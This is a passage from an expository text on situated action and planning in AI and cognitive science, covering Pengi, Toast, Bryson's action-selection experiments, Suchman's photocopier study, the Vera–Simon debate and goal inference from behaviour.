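Agre and David Chapman designed Pengi, a program that plays the video game Pengo, and Chapman did most of the programming. The player controls a penguin on a board covered with ice cubes and bees. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it, and the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube into it. The bees drift towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a fixed plan of attack usually fails. The bee flies off, another comes into range, or something knocks the chosen cube out of the way.

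A conventional planning program would keep a model of the board in which every object had its own name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61. It would use the model to work out a sequence of moves, then carry them out. Pengi repeatedly checks the board and chooses what to do next, without such a model or a planned sequence.

Pengi picks out objects by their relation to the penguin and by their role in what the penguin is doing. Agre calls this "deictic representation", after words such as "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. For example, the-bee-I-am-attacking is whichever bee the penguin is currently attacking, so a different bee fills the role when the penguin switches targets. Agre calls such a role an entity and a fact about it an aspect, for example the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me. The long names are labels for the programmers, and the program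 does not process the words in them.

Suppose the penguin and a bee are on opposite sides of an ice cube. If the bee is closer, it may reach the cube first and kick it at the penguin, so Pengi should move the penguin out of the way. If the bee is moving away from the cube, this is less urgent. A program that named each bee would need a general rule containing a variable, and would have to work out which bee the variable stood for each time. Pengi doesn't need this step, because anything it can do about the-bee-I-am-attacking applies to any bee in that role.

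Pengi still has to connect the role to something on the screen. Its visual system has six markers, which work like fingers held on a picture, except that a marker on a moving object moves with it. About twenty visual operations use these markers or search the scene, for instance to find a bee near a marked spot or to check whether two objects are in line. If Pengi has just kicked a cube to the right, it can scan right from the marker on that cube and put a second marker on the first object in its path, which is the one the cube will hit.

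Agre describes Pengi's best trick, which it uses when no cube is in line with a bee:

1. Pengi looks for a cube that it could kick along a clear channel until it hits a second cube and stops in line with the bee.
2. The penguin kicks the first cube, which slides into position.
3. Pengi sees a cube, a bee and a clear channel between them.
4. The penguin goes round behind the cube and kicks it at the bee.

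Pengi makes the second kick because a cube is now in line with a bee, not because it has stored the two-kick trick as a plan. It would do the same if the cube had been there from the start. If the bee flies away after the first kick, Pengi no longer has a reason to make the second. Pengi can also drop the trick for a better opportunity, which a program that only checks whether its plan is still working would miss.

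Because Pengi looks again so often, its decision-making part can be very simple. It consists entirely of combinational logic, which means electronic gates (here simulated in software) whose output depends only on their present input. Pengi as a whole does have a little memory. The markers hold their places, and delay lines keep the latest visual results available for one more cycle so that the program can identify which query it was making.

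Agre reports that Pengi plays a little better than he does and wins from time to time. Chapman, an expert player, uses some tactics that he and Agre could not describe well enough to build into the program. Pengi has advantages that an ant on a beach lacks. It can always see the whole board, and its visual system reads the positions of objects directly from the game's internal data instead of processing an image.

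Pengi has no general ability to simulate the future, but its designers had studied the game and knew what tends to happen next. They foresaw the trick with two cubes when they built the circuitry, so arguably they did the planning before the game began. Agre objects that calling the circuitry a plan would make the word so broad that it was nearly useless. He is right that the circuitry is not a list of steps. But Pengi's success is better evidence of how little an agent needs once it has suitable tactics than of how an agent could acquire them. Vera and Simon later argued that such systems are symbolic after all.

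### One cup with two roles

Picking things out by role can cause mistakes. Agre describes drinking coffee outside a café and putting his mug on his newspaper to stop it blowing away. A little later he lifted the mug to take a sip, and the paper began to blow away again. He had not connected the mug's two roles, as the cup he was drinking from and as the paperweight.

Kirsh would say that he lacked a judgement of identity at that moment, and Kirsh thinks that making such judgements is one of the things concepts are for. Pengi would have a similar difficulty if one bee were more dangerous than the rest, because it has no lasting name for any bee. Agre replies that people find it almost impossible to follow one monster in a video game. When people need to keep track of one object among many similar ones, they usually mark it or put it in a special place. He admits that proper names are sometimes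 useful, but treats them as part of language, which an agent can use in addition to deictic representation. His reply is convincing for bees and coat-hangers, but less so for people, whom we often need to recognise in places and roles where we have never met them before.

### Machinery parsimony

Agre built Pengi according to a rule he calls machinery parsimony, which is to postulate "the simplest machinery that is consistent with the dynamic phenomena you understand". He uses "dynamic" to mean a regularity in how an agent and its surroundings interact. For example, if you always take a bowl from the top of a stack and put it back on top, the bowls you never use gradually sink to the bottom. This order comes from a simple habit and the way stacks work, without anyone intending or planning it. Agre also applies the term to Simon's ant, whose dynamics are everything there is to say about how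 the ant and the beach interact.

The researcher therefore has to study the activity before designing anything. If the design then seems to need an extra part, such as a memory or a map, Agre advises going back to see what people actually do. They often manage without one by looking, leaving things where they will find them, or asking someone. Applying this rule led Pengi's designers to replace its latches, components that store a value until something changes it, with delay lines. They found that keeping visual results for one extra cycle was enough.

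The rule is a useful check on researchers who explain every regularity in behaviour by assuming there is a copy of it in the head. But its results are only as good as their knowledge of the activity. Someone who had watched desert ants only on a flat salt pan would have had no reason to think they could correct for slopes, though they can. Living things may also have more machinery than they need, since evolution modifies existing designs.

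Agre does not claim that Pengi proves anything about people. He says its ability to play the game "certainly proves nothing about making breakfast".

### Toast and its kitchen

Another program, Toast, simulates a short-order breakfast cook in a kitchen. *Computational Research on Interaction and Agency* (Agre, 1995) reports that Toast can decide what to do by an extremely simple mechanism because its designers found useful structures in its simulated world. Agre and Horswill explain why this kitchen makes cooking so easy.

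Most things in the kitchen are either materials or tools. A material goes through a fixed series of states. An egg, for example, goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, and at each stage only one action will move it on. A tool, such as a whisk, gets dirty, but washing it makes it ready again without affecting anything else. On each cycle, Toast does the following:

1. It chooses a material that it is already cooking.
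2. It looks up the action that will take the material to its next state.
3. If the action needs tools and they are clean, it performs the action.
4. If a tool is dirty, it cleans the tool instead.

In one run, Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table, and clean up. While the butter for the omelette was melting, it started the toast, and while the bread was in the toaster, it put out the cutlery. When the toast popped up, Toast buttered it, then poured the omelette into the pan. Toast keeps no plan or model of the kitchen from one action to the next, though an observer might easily think it had drawn up a schedule.

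Agre and Horswill prove that this works by starting from a much simpler kitchen. They describe an environment as a set of states S and a set of actions A, each of which turns one state into another. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. With one egg, no tools and a set G of goal states, the policy for state s is:

p(s) = do nothing, if s is in G; otherwise, take the one action that advances the egg.

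This succeeds as long as the egg has not already passed the goal. A self-cleaning tool would not change the problem, and a tool that the agent can always clean before use changes it little. With several eggs, however, the agent has to keep returning to the right one. If it always works on the leftmost uncooked egg, that egg remains the leftmost uncooked one until it is done, so the agent finishes it before moving on, without having to remember which egg it chose. If the agent picked uncooked eggs in no particular order from an endless supply, it might break one after another and never cook any.

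Toast can also work on several dishes at once if it uses the kitchen to keep track of them. In the original version, Toast treated any egg that was no longer in its starting state as one it was cooking. In a later version, eggs in progress were on the counter or in the pan and idle eggs stayed in the refrigerator, so Toast could find an egg it had already started by facing the counter and looking for one. In another arrangement, Toast turned back and forth between two work areas, each with its own egg, and the direction it faced determined which egg it was cooking.

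Because Toast stores this information in the kitchen, a helper who changes things there can advance its work or mislead it. If the helper beat one of the eggs, Toast would carry on from there, because it acts on the egg's present state. But if the helper put a half-prepared egg back in the refrigerator, the version of Toast that relies on position would treat the egg as idle. This mistake would reveal how Toast keeps track of its task, just as an ant's mistakes reveal how it navigates after an experimenter has carried it away from its feeder.

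The proof for several tasks assumes that no task disturbs the objects of another, that each task gets its turn after a finite number of steps, and that the agent can always do nothing and leave everything unchanged. Agre and Horswill acknowledge that the last assumption is not trivial. On a real stove, an egg keeps cooking while the cook is busy elsewhere, so getting a turn eventually may not be soon enough.

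### Surroundings that agents arrange

Agre and Horswill use the word "lifeworld" for an environment described in terms of the customary activities that take place in it. A cat and a person can share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds, since cupboards, window sills and balls of yarn matter to them in different ways. The idea resembles Newell and Simon's task environment, but Agre and Horswill give more weight to the habits and conventions that keep a place in order.

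One example is a hospital. Germs are invisible, so nobody can tell by looking whether an instrument is sterile. Staff therefore use routines and places to keep track of what is clean. A tongue depressor counts as clean if it is in its paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. People keep washing their hands even when there are no patients. Each nurse can decide more easily what to do because everyone has kept up the arrangement beforehand.

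Unlike the ant's beach, a well-kept kitchen makes the task simpler, because the cook and other people have put things where they belong. Their earlier behaviour created some of the kitchen's order, which in turn accounts for some of the order in the cook's behaviour.

Agre and Horswill do not claim "any vast generality" for Toast's design, although they expect the same kinds of structure to occur in many other places. The program shows that an agent can make breakfast in this kitchen without a schedule, but finding out whether human cooks use one requires studying people. Agre and Horswill cite experiments by Ballard and colleagues, published in 1995, in which people preferred to look at a scene again instead of memorising it. The experimenters could change the scene during an eye movement without the subjects noticing. This is better evidence about human memory than Toast's success, though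 it concerns only how much people track while they work, and they may still plan ahead in other ways.

### Traces left for others

Agents can also coordinate their work through the changes they make to a shared environment. This is called stigmergy. In a wasps' nest, the cells that some wasps have built can prompt others to add the next ones. No wasp needs to direct the others or to picture the finished nest.

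Dawson and colleagues contrast stigmergy with the theory that insects inherit a program for building. They treat the environment itself as the program, and they connect stigmergy directly with Simon's ant. However, wasps build the structure that guides their later work, while Simon's ant walks round dunelets it did not make. Toast, working alone, does something similar to the wasps when it leaves a broken egg on the counter and later finds it there.

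Dawson and his co-authors explore stigmergy with a LEGO robot called the Lemming, which collects and sorts coloured bricks. Its program has layers for driving, dodging obstacles, seeking bricks and responding to their colours, and another layer that combines their effects on the motors. Whenever a Lemming moves a brick, it changes what the next robot will find. They run one robot, then two, then three, and ask whether the group has a collective intelligence. They also analyse how bricks come to collect in corners. The shape of the room has to be part of the explanation, though a person who saw only a tidy corner might suppose that the robots had a rule for corners.

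Another of their robots attempts a task used to study how animals find their bearings in an enclosed space. Some psychologists explain the animals' behaviour by supposing that the animals represent the geometry of their surroundings. The robot has layers for driving, escaping when stuck, following walls and responding to a light. If such a robot made the same errors as an animal, the errors alone would not prove that the animal represents geometry.

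### How much should an agent attend to at once?

In Brooks's robots and in Pengi, many parts operate in parallel, ready to respond to any change. Some researchers concluded that a reactive agent must keep every part of its intelligence active all the time. Several rejected hierarchical control because they thought it made agents slow and rigid. Bryson tested these views in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* by comparing two programs in a simulated world that Toby Tyrrell created in 1993.

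Each program controls a small animal that has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid other dangers, groom itself, sleep in its den and mate. A program's score is the number of times its animal mates in its life. The animal often misperceives anything that is not right next to it, and it is blind at night. Tyrrell had made four versions of the world, which differ, for example, in how well the animal sees and how much energy its actions take.

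Tyrrell's own program, the Extended Rosenblatt and Payton architecture (ERP), had done best in his earlier tests. It has a hierarchy whose parts are all constantly active. Higher parts pass weighted preferences to lower ones, and the program chooses only at the level of individual actions, taking the one with the most support. This lets it choose an action that serves several needs at once. Bryson's program, Edmund, checks a few basic drives, such as fleeing and mating, in order of priority. It then follows only one branch of its hierarchy, which can contain short fixed sequences of actions. Edmund therefore commits itself early and ignores many alternatives that ERP would keep open until the end.

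Bryson ran about 6,600 trials. The average numbers of matings were:

| World | Edmund | ERP | Edmund, scarce food | ERP, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With the original food supply, Edmund did significantly better in three worlds and significantly worse in the fourth. Over all four, it averaged about 8.5 against 8.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. When food was scarce, the averages were about 8.3 and 6.1, and that difference was significant.

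Edmund was also much simpler to specify. It had 42 basic actions and sensing operations, organised by 7 prioritised lists and 23 action sequences, while ERP had 339 nodes. Edmund used 26 numerical thresholds and ERP used 264 weights. Bryson concludes that ignoring some information can be worthwhile despite the drawbacks, because it makes a good design easier for a person or evolution to find.

Part of Edmund's advantage may come from extra tuning, because she revised it repeatedly while ERP ran as Tyrrell had left it. Her first version of Edmund only pursued mates. It lived less than half a day on average but still mated about twice. She then added other behaviours and corrected problems as she saw them. For example, cats often killed the animal while it froze to avoid notice, so she stopped it freezing when a cat was near. She also tried 4,400 settings of six thresholds, and the best raised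 Edmund's score by 25 per cent. After Edmund lost in variant 3, she revised it again. The worlds with scarce food are a fairer test if she had not tuned Edmund to them.

Edmund comes closer to the intermediate view than a purely reactive program does. Its fixed sequences are small plans, but it starts one only in response to what it perceives, and it does not assume that an action has worked. In variant 3, however, where running and mating take much less energy, ERP outperformed Edmund whether food was plentiful or scarce.

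## Observations of people using plans, and the dispute that followed

Toast can make breakfast without a schedule, but finding out whether human cooks do the same requires watching them. Suchman, who held that all human action resembles the Trukese navigator's steering, watched people copy documents for her doctoral dissertation in anthropology. The resulting book appeared in 1987, with a revised edition in 2007. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls it a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of cognitive science.

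### The photocopier and its instructions

Customers had complained that one of Xerox's large photocopiers was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching people use it for the first time. They were visibly confused, and she was too. She concluded that she needed videotape to understand what was going wrong.

For the main study, the copier had a computer attached that displayed instructions on a screen. The user began by answering questions about the originals and the copies they wanted. The system treated the answers as a statement of the user's goal and selected a procedure for reaching it. It also treated the user as someone carrying out that procedure, although its sensors registered only a few things, such as an open cover or paper in a tray. It chose each instruction like this:

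1. It started with the last step of the procedure and checked whether that step was complete.
2. If not, it checked the step's requirements, for example that the cover over the glass was closed.
3. If the machine did not meet a requirement, the system went back to the earlier step that would meet it.
4. It displayed the instruction for that step, and checked again when a sensor registered a change.

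This method spared users some needless instructions. Two users who were copying a journal found that its pages were larger than standard paper, so they started the job again with a reduction. The journal was already on the glass and the cover was closed. The system had no record of their first attempt and could not detect the journal, but it could detect the closed cover, so it skipped the instructions for three actions and displayed the one to press the Start button.

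The system had a plan for the whole job, but it chose each instruction based on the machine's current state, much as Toast chooses each action based on the state of an egg. Its mistakes are therefore not simply those of an agent that follows a fixed list.

### A second attempt at the same job

All the participants were using the system for the first time, though Suchman does not say how many there were. She assigned tasks that she knew to be hard for new users, then recorded people as they worked without help. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because two people working together tell each other what they think is happening.

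She divided her transcripts into four columns. Two were for the user's actions, one for those the machine could detect and one for those it could not. The other two were for what the machine displayed and the designers' reasons for displaying it. This let her compare what the users were trying to do with what the machine was responding to.

The two users with the journal wanted two-sided copies. The copier could make these only from loose pages, so they first copied the journal page by page on the glass to make a loose "master copy". When they ran the master copy through the machine, the pages came out in the wrong order, and they decided to try again from the master copy.

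They left their job description unchanged because they still thought of the job as copying a journal. The system therefore displayed the instruction to lift the top of the machine and put the journal on the glass. One of them expected it to continue once "it realizes that we've done all that". When nothing had changed after about eight seconds, they opened the job description, left it as it was and told the system to proceed. The same instruction came back. They then tried to trick the system by lifting the top and lowering it again. The next instruction appeared briefly before the first one returned. Suchman notes that the trick would have worked if they had also opened and closed the sliding cover over the glass.

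Finally, one of them suggested going back and answering no to the question of whether the original was bound. "Not anymore," said the other. The system then switched to the procedure for loose pages.

The users and the machine were both, in a sense, doing the job again, but the users were copying from the master while the machine was giving instructions for the journal. The users had the same goal as before but had now done more of the work, which the system could not detect with its sensors. Its lack of a history had done no harm when they restarted with the reduction, because the closed cover happened to indicate the right next step, but this time the state of the machine was misleading.

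One could object that this shows only that the system was badly equipped. If it had stored the fact that a master copy existed, it might have asked which original the users wanted to copy. Suchman considers a similar objection to another episode and accepts that a designer could easily add a test for that mistake. But she says such a test is only a substitute for hearing what the users say to each other, which is how an observer learns what they intend. Different misunderstandings would need different tests, and some are easier to test for than others. This is a good argument that designers can't foresee everything, but it doesn't rule out that better memory and sensors would improve the system.

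### Conversational habits

Many of the users' troubles came from treating the machine's displays as a person's replies. Suchman finds that they expected a new instruction to mean their last action was correct, and silence to mean it was incomplete. They took a repeated instruction to mean they should do the action again, or had done it wrong.

These are reasonable expectations in conversation, but they fail with a machine that can return to an earlier stage. Several users, told to slide the cover over the glass, closed the whole top of the machine instead. This undid their previous step, so the system again displayed the instruction to open the top. One pair thought this was a new instruction and concluded that they must have closed the cover correctly, although one of them remarked that she hadn't slid anything, only "banged it down". Other users recognised the instruction but could not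 see why it had returned. One reread it, found that she had done everything in it, and decided that the machine was supposed to continue by itself.

In another case, two users wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The screen displayed an instruction to load all the pages, but they loaded only the first, as an older copier would have required. The machine made four copies of that page and displayed a message that the copies were complete. One user then replaced the first page with the second. The machine's sensors detected only that there was still a document in the feeder, so the screen displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought she had already done so. She waited for the machine to copy the second page, but it could not continue until she emptied the feeder.

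Users could also see a fault where there was none. Two people who wanted five copies of a bound document thought something had gone wrong when a single sheet came out. The machine was working normally, and the sheet was the first page of their master copy. The machine gave them only the next instruction, which made no sense to them because they thought the last step had failed.

The instructions helped people find the machine's parts, but people also used the machine to interpret the instructions. One pair was stuck in the loop with the cover until one of them noticed the word "slide", looked at the machine again and found a part that slid. Another user understood "lift up and to the left" only after looking at a picture and seeing that the whole top was supposed to move.

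### Plans as resources

Suchman concludes that plans are resources for action and do not determine its course. People use them to think about what they will do and to explain what they have done. A plan made in advance has to be vague, because nobody knows exactly what the circumstances will be. She does not regard the vagueness as a defect, since it leaves people free to work out the details as they act. An account given afterwards leaves out most of the improvising.

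Suchman illustrates this with a story that the philosopher John Searle credits to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the end they have identical lists. Searle is interested in how the lists differ in purpose. The shopper has to buy what is on his list, while the detective has to record whatever the shopper takes. Suchman adds that neither list describes how the man did his shopping, such as which aisles he went down first, how he found the butter or why he chose one brand over another.

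This argument supports the claim that a plan leaves much of an action undecided. Suchman sometimes seems to make the stronger claim that plans do not produce action at all. In a passage that Vera and Simon quote from her 1987 book, she says plans are a product of our reasoning about action and "not... the generative mechanism of the action".

The photocopier study does not support this stronger claim. When the pair with the journal finally got out of their difficulty, one of them first proposed that they go back to the beginning, change only the answer about binding, and proceed. They then did those things in that order. They formed this small plan in the middle of the job, but it apparently controlled what they did next, so Miller, Galanter and Pribram would have recognised it as a Plan.

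Suchman could accept the example, because she expects people to deliberate when something goes wrong. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, she says that we tend not to notice equipment while we are using it successfully. A blind man with a cane notices the kerb rather than the cane. If the equipment fails or is unfamiliar, people stop, inspect it and may work out a procedure. First-time users of a difficult copier are in this position. The study is therefore good evidence about how people recover from confusion, but weak evidence about the smooth, habitual activity in which she thinks plans matter least.

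### Agre's routines and the limits of a few episodes

Agre looked at habitual activity more directly by observing his own routines. One example concerns a record player, and another, about a coat caught in a door, extends over four days. He uses such cases to support his alternative to the planning view, which treats the unexpected as marginal. He thinks that people improvise all the time, and that their activity is organised because of how they interact with familiar surroundings.

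Observing oneself can reveal thoughts that a camera would miss, and following one routine for several days can show how it changes. But Agre was the subject, the observer and the theorist. Suchman rejected people's reports as data because they rest on remembered circumstances and leave out the fleeting details she wanted to study. Her objection applies to Agre's notes too, unless he wrote everything down as it happened. Someone also can't rule out a plan just because they didn't notice one. Vera and Simon point out that people recognise a friend without being aware of the features they used, and a stored plan might likewise guide someone without their noticing.

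Videotape avoids some of these problems, because other researchers can look at the same events and disagree about them. A single recorded episode is enough to show that a kind of misunderstanding can happen. Several similar ones suggest that it isn't a quirk of one person, and Suchman found the loop with the cover in several recordings. But we can't estimate from her study how often people plan or what share of copying jobs end in confusion, because she chose the tasks for their difficulty and had no comparison group. She thought controlled experiments would be premature, since an experimenter has to know which conditions matter before varying them. This is a fair reason to start with observation, but the general claim about human action still needs testing.

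### Vera and Simon's reply

In the January 1993 issue of *Cognitive Science*, which was devoted to situated action, Vera and Simon defended the theory that intelligence depends on symbols. They defined a symbol broadly, as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that refers to something, such as an object, a sensation or a movement. It need not be a word, and the person who has it need not be conscious of it.

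They argue that a symbol system can act in several ways. It can build a representation of a situation, use it to plan, and carry out the plan. It can also respond at once, without planning, when a perceived pattern triggers a movement. Or it can keep alternating between perceiving, thinking and acting, with or without a long-term strategy. They also deny that their tradition ever neglected surroundings, and quote the 1969 edition of Simon's book on how much of the complexity of human behaviour may come from the environment.

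Vera and Simon object in particular to an example in Suchman's 1987 book. Someone about to canoe through rapids might plan a course down the river, but when it comes to handling the currents, Suchman says, "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on your skills. They reply that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out, and that stunt performers often attribute almost all of their work to planning. Vera and Simon see a plan for the rapids as a strategy that includes a rough route and ways of recovering from deviations. Canoeists will swerve to avoid a rock, then aim to get back to the route. A good route also means fewer emergencies in which they have to improvise.

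The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Vera and Simon acknowledge in a footnote that Suchman, on the same page, allows that the plan may determine where the canoeist starts from. They also accept that avoiding an immediate obstacle takes precedence over the plan. The two sides still disagree about whether the plan continues to influence the canoeist between obstacles. Researchers could help settle this by observing, for example, whether canoeists who have planned different routes return to different parts of the river after the same swerve, but neither side reports such a study.

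### A puzzle solved with and without a plan

Vera and Simon use the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to show that a program built from symbols can act without a plan. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

One program solves it by breaking the task into smaller tasks. To move three disks from peg A to peg C, it has to move the top two to B, then the largest to C, and then the other two to C. It keeps a list of unfinished goals and never needs to look at the pegs. The other program looks at the pegs before every move. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on C and tries to move it there. If another disk is in the way, it tries to move that one to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a move it can make.

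With three disks, both programs finish in seven moves. Suppose that after the third move, when the largest disk is alone on A and the others are on B, somebody puts the smallest disk on C. The program with the list will try to put the largest disk on top of the smallest. Vera and Simon say that outside interference leaves it in "deep and incurable trouble". The program that looks will find the smallest disk in the way, move it back to B and carry on.

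The difference resembles the one between the walker with a stored list of steps and the walker that follows a rule, but both of these programs use symbols. The example therefore shows that a program can use symbols without planning, but it does not refute Suchman's claim about what people do.

Research on people is more relevant to that claim. According to Vera and Simon, beginners often solve the puzzle by looking, and shift towards planning whole sequences of moves as they become more skilled. This fits poorly with the idea that people plan mainly when a task is unfamiliar. Practice appears to have the opposite effect in driving, since learners think about the steering wheel and experienced drivers do not. Whether people plan more or less as they gain skill therefore seems to depend on the task.

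Vera and Simon also report Jill Larkin's work on tasks in which people rely on what they can see. Of the 100 coffee-making errors she observed, 70 occurred because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. These errors suggest that people were relying on what they could see of the equipment to judge how far they had got. Similarly, the system on the photocopier went wrong because the state of the machine did not show that a master copy existed.

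Two larger systems combine quick responses with planning. Phoenix simulates the fighting of forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Each simulated bulldozer has reflexes that move it away from flames within seconds, and a separate planning component whose plans may take hours to carry out. If a reflex makes a bulldozer miss a planned meeting with another, the planning component detects this at its next routine check and has to revise the actions. Navlab, a robot vehicle, drove itself through half a mile of suburban streets with three intersections. One version used a neural network to stay on the road, but the network could not select a left turn to reach a destination, so the vehicle also needed a map and a planned route.

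### What depends on the words

Vera and Simon count Pengi as symbolic too. They say that "the-bee-I-am-chasing" refers to something in the game, just as "the largest disk in the way" refers to something in the puzzle. In their view, the phrase is a symbol even though it may later refer to a different bee, just as "this" and "she" are symbols even though what they refer to changes. They also point out that Pengi's markers are part of the program, not the game, so Pengi does represent its surroundings.

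This is convincing if a symbol is anything that refers. But Vera and Simon treat even the activity of a single neuron as a symbol, and say that DNA represents information symbolically. In this sense, anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them seems to use symbols. At the end of their article, they describe a symbol system more strictly, as one that can build, store and modify complex structures of patterns. Calling Pengi symbolic by this standard is a more interesting claim but also a more doubtful one, because its decision-making part stores nothing.

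Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation*, attacks the broad definition in the same issue. He rejects the hypothesis that structures in the nervous system are similar in kind to the symbols people create and use. In a computer model, a representation is a stored description that a person has written and can interpret. Representations in the brain, he argues, are neither fixed nor written in a language. Clancey accepts that it can be useful to call words, smoke signals and maps in the brain all "symbols", but says that scientists studying symbols have to distinguish between them. Vera and Simon can answer that they never claimed to know how the brain stores its symbols, but if they make no claim about the form of these symbols, we learn less about the brain from their theory than we seem to.

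Agre and Suchman also replied in the issue, Suchman in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Agre had already objected to stretching the word "plan" to cover Pengi's circuitry. In her thesis, Suchman says that describing purposeful action as in accord with plans and goals merely repeats that it is purposeful, and does not explain how people work out what to do in a particular situation. This is a good answer to the idea that a plan is any strategy that takes account of circumstances. If someone who swerves round a rock and someone who does not are both following the plan, the word no longer helps us predict what either will do. But if the strategy includes where to go after the rock, we can still use it to predict that, so the broad use of the word is not always empty.

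The article *Situated cognition* agrees that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims, but thinks they overlooked a reading that may contain a revolutionary insight. It holds that the whole debate turns on puzzles familiar from the history of philosophy and psychology. Some of the disagreements do look like this, but others are open to evidence:

| Question | What would settle it |
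|---|---|
| Can a program built from symbols act without a plan? | Building one, as Vera and Simon describe |
| Do people doing a particular task follow a course they chose beforehand? | Observing them, and changing the task partway through |
| Does the brain store fixed forms like those in a program's memory? | Studies of the brain |
| Is a role such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing" a symbol? | A choice of definition |
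| Is a strategy that adapts to circumstances a plan? | A choice of definition |

Vera and Simon say that whether human behaviour is situated is an empirical question, with different answers for different kinds of behaviour. Studying each kind separately is a more promising way to continue the dispute than asking whether human action in general is planned.

### Obstacle or support

Both sides use Simon's ant to support their view. In their 1987 paper on Pengi, Agre and Chapman compared a video-game player to the ant, suggesting that the player's complex activity may result from using simple strategies in a complex world. Vera and Simon agree that the ant almost certainly has no permanent, central representation of the beach, and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. But they think higher animals need more than this, and give the example of a chimpanzee that someone carries to hidden food.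 The chimpanzee later takes the most direct route back to the food, whatever route the person used. The desert ants' shortcut between two feeders weakens this contrast, because it shows that taking a direct route does not require a map.

The two sides also describe the world differently. In the planning model, as Suchman presents it, a situation is a set of conditions that help or hinder a person's progress towards a goal. She thinks this leaves out most of how surroundings help people. People don't have to keep the world in their heads, because they can look at it when they need to, and others can usually see it too. Agre goes further and calls the familiar world basically benign.

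Whether a feature of the copier helped or hindered people depended on what they were trying to do and what they already believed. The sliding part helped one pair understand the instruction about the cover, but several users who closed the wrong part were sent back to the start and didn't understand why. The picture of the machine helped one user, but the reassuring message about finished copies misled another.

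In the same way, a tussock may block an ant's path on one journey and serve as a landmark on the next. The intermediate view can therefore include both sides' descriptions of the world, as long as "the obstacles an agent meets" is changed to "the surroundings an agent meets". Vera and Simon come close to this view when they regret that the failure of pure planning led researchers to the opposite extreme instead of "a more sophisticated intermediate strategy".

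Suchman's view of goals is harder to reconcile with Simon's ant. She says that people often do not know in advance what they want. They come across a situation they like and only then treat it as what they were aiming for all along. Someone browsing in a bookshop may behave like this. If so, they are not acting on a goal they already had, and the comparison with an ant heading home fails. But her study could not test this idea, because she told the participants what to copy before they began.

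## Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour

Suchman knew her participants' goal because she had told them what to copy, and biologists who catch an ant carrying a crumb know that it is going home. Simon's friend, however, sees only a line on paper, without the beach, and has to work out from it what the traveller was trying to reach.

Since about 2000, computer scientists have studied a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns behaviour that earns them. In the inverse problem, the program is given the behaviour and has to infer which rewards that behaviour serves.

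### Two observers of one path

The walker on the grid illustrates what the friend is missing. Suppose either a goal-seeker or a random walker left the path EENNEEENEENNEEE. Both step north when a pebble blocks the way east. When the way east is free, the goal-seeker goes east with probability 0.9 and north with probability 0.1, while the random walker goes each way with probability 0.5. These probabilities are invented.

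An observer who can see the pebbles reasons like this:

1. The walker went east ten times, and each time it could have gone north instead. The goal-seeker is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as the random walker to make each of these choices.
2. The walker went north five times, each time because a pebble blocked the way east. Either walker would have done the same, so these steps favour neither.
3. The path therefore favours the goal-seeker by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1.

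A second observer sees only the line and assumes that the ground is bare, so the five steps north look like lapses. The goal-seeker lapses with probability 0.1 and the random walker goes north with probability 0.5, so each step north multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-seeker by 0.2. The other ten steps each multiply those odds by 1.8. The result is 1.8¹⁰ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.11, which is about 9 to 1 in favour of the random walker.

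Leaving out the pebbles causes most of the error, whether the observer assumes that the goal-seeker's reliability is 0.9 or, not knowing it, averages over every value from 0 to 1. With averaging, the odds are 93 to 1 in favour of the goal-seeker if the observer takes the pebbles into account, but about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the random walker if not.

A longer path would give stronger evidence of a preferred direction. Over ten stretches like this one, a walker that goes east two thirds of the time fits the line about 4,900 times better than one with no preference. Simon was right that an underlying direction can be visible even when the beach isn't shown. But the friend would still underestimate how strongly the ant prefers that direction, because a strong preference on rough ground looks like a weak one on smooth ground.

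Besides the obstacles, the observer needs a list of possible goals, some idea of how reliably the walker acts on its goal, and an alternative to compare it with. Even then, one path may fit several goals. The fifteen steps are also a shortest route to the cell (10,5), so the walker may have been heading for that cell and not just any cell in column 10. Removing the pebble at (6,2) would separate these two goals, because a walker that only wants to reach column 10 would then finish at (10,2). An observer who can change the ground can therefore learn things about the walker's goal that the original path doesn't show.

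### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In what he calls the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe, given its senses and situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do what best serves those wants. Another method, which he calls the physical stance, is to predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

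*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone, a thermostat and part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. We gain nothing by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground, because we would still have to explain why it falls in a parabola. According to Dennett, a thermostat is the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance works. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short descriptions of it. The part of AlphaGo chooses strong moves without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win takes only a few words. The ant can likewise have a goal in Dennett's sense without having a plan.

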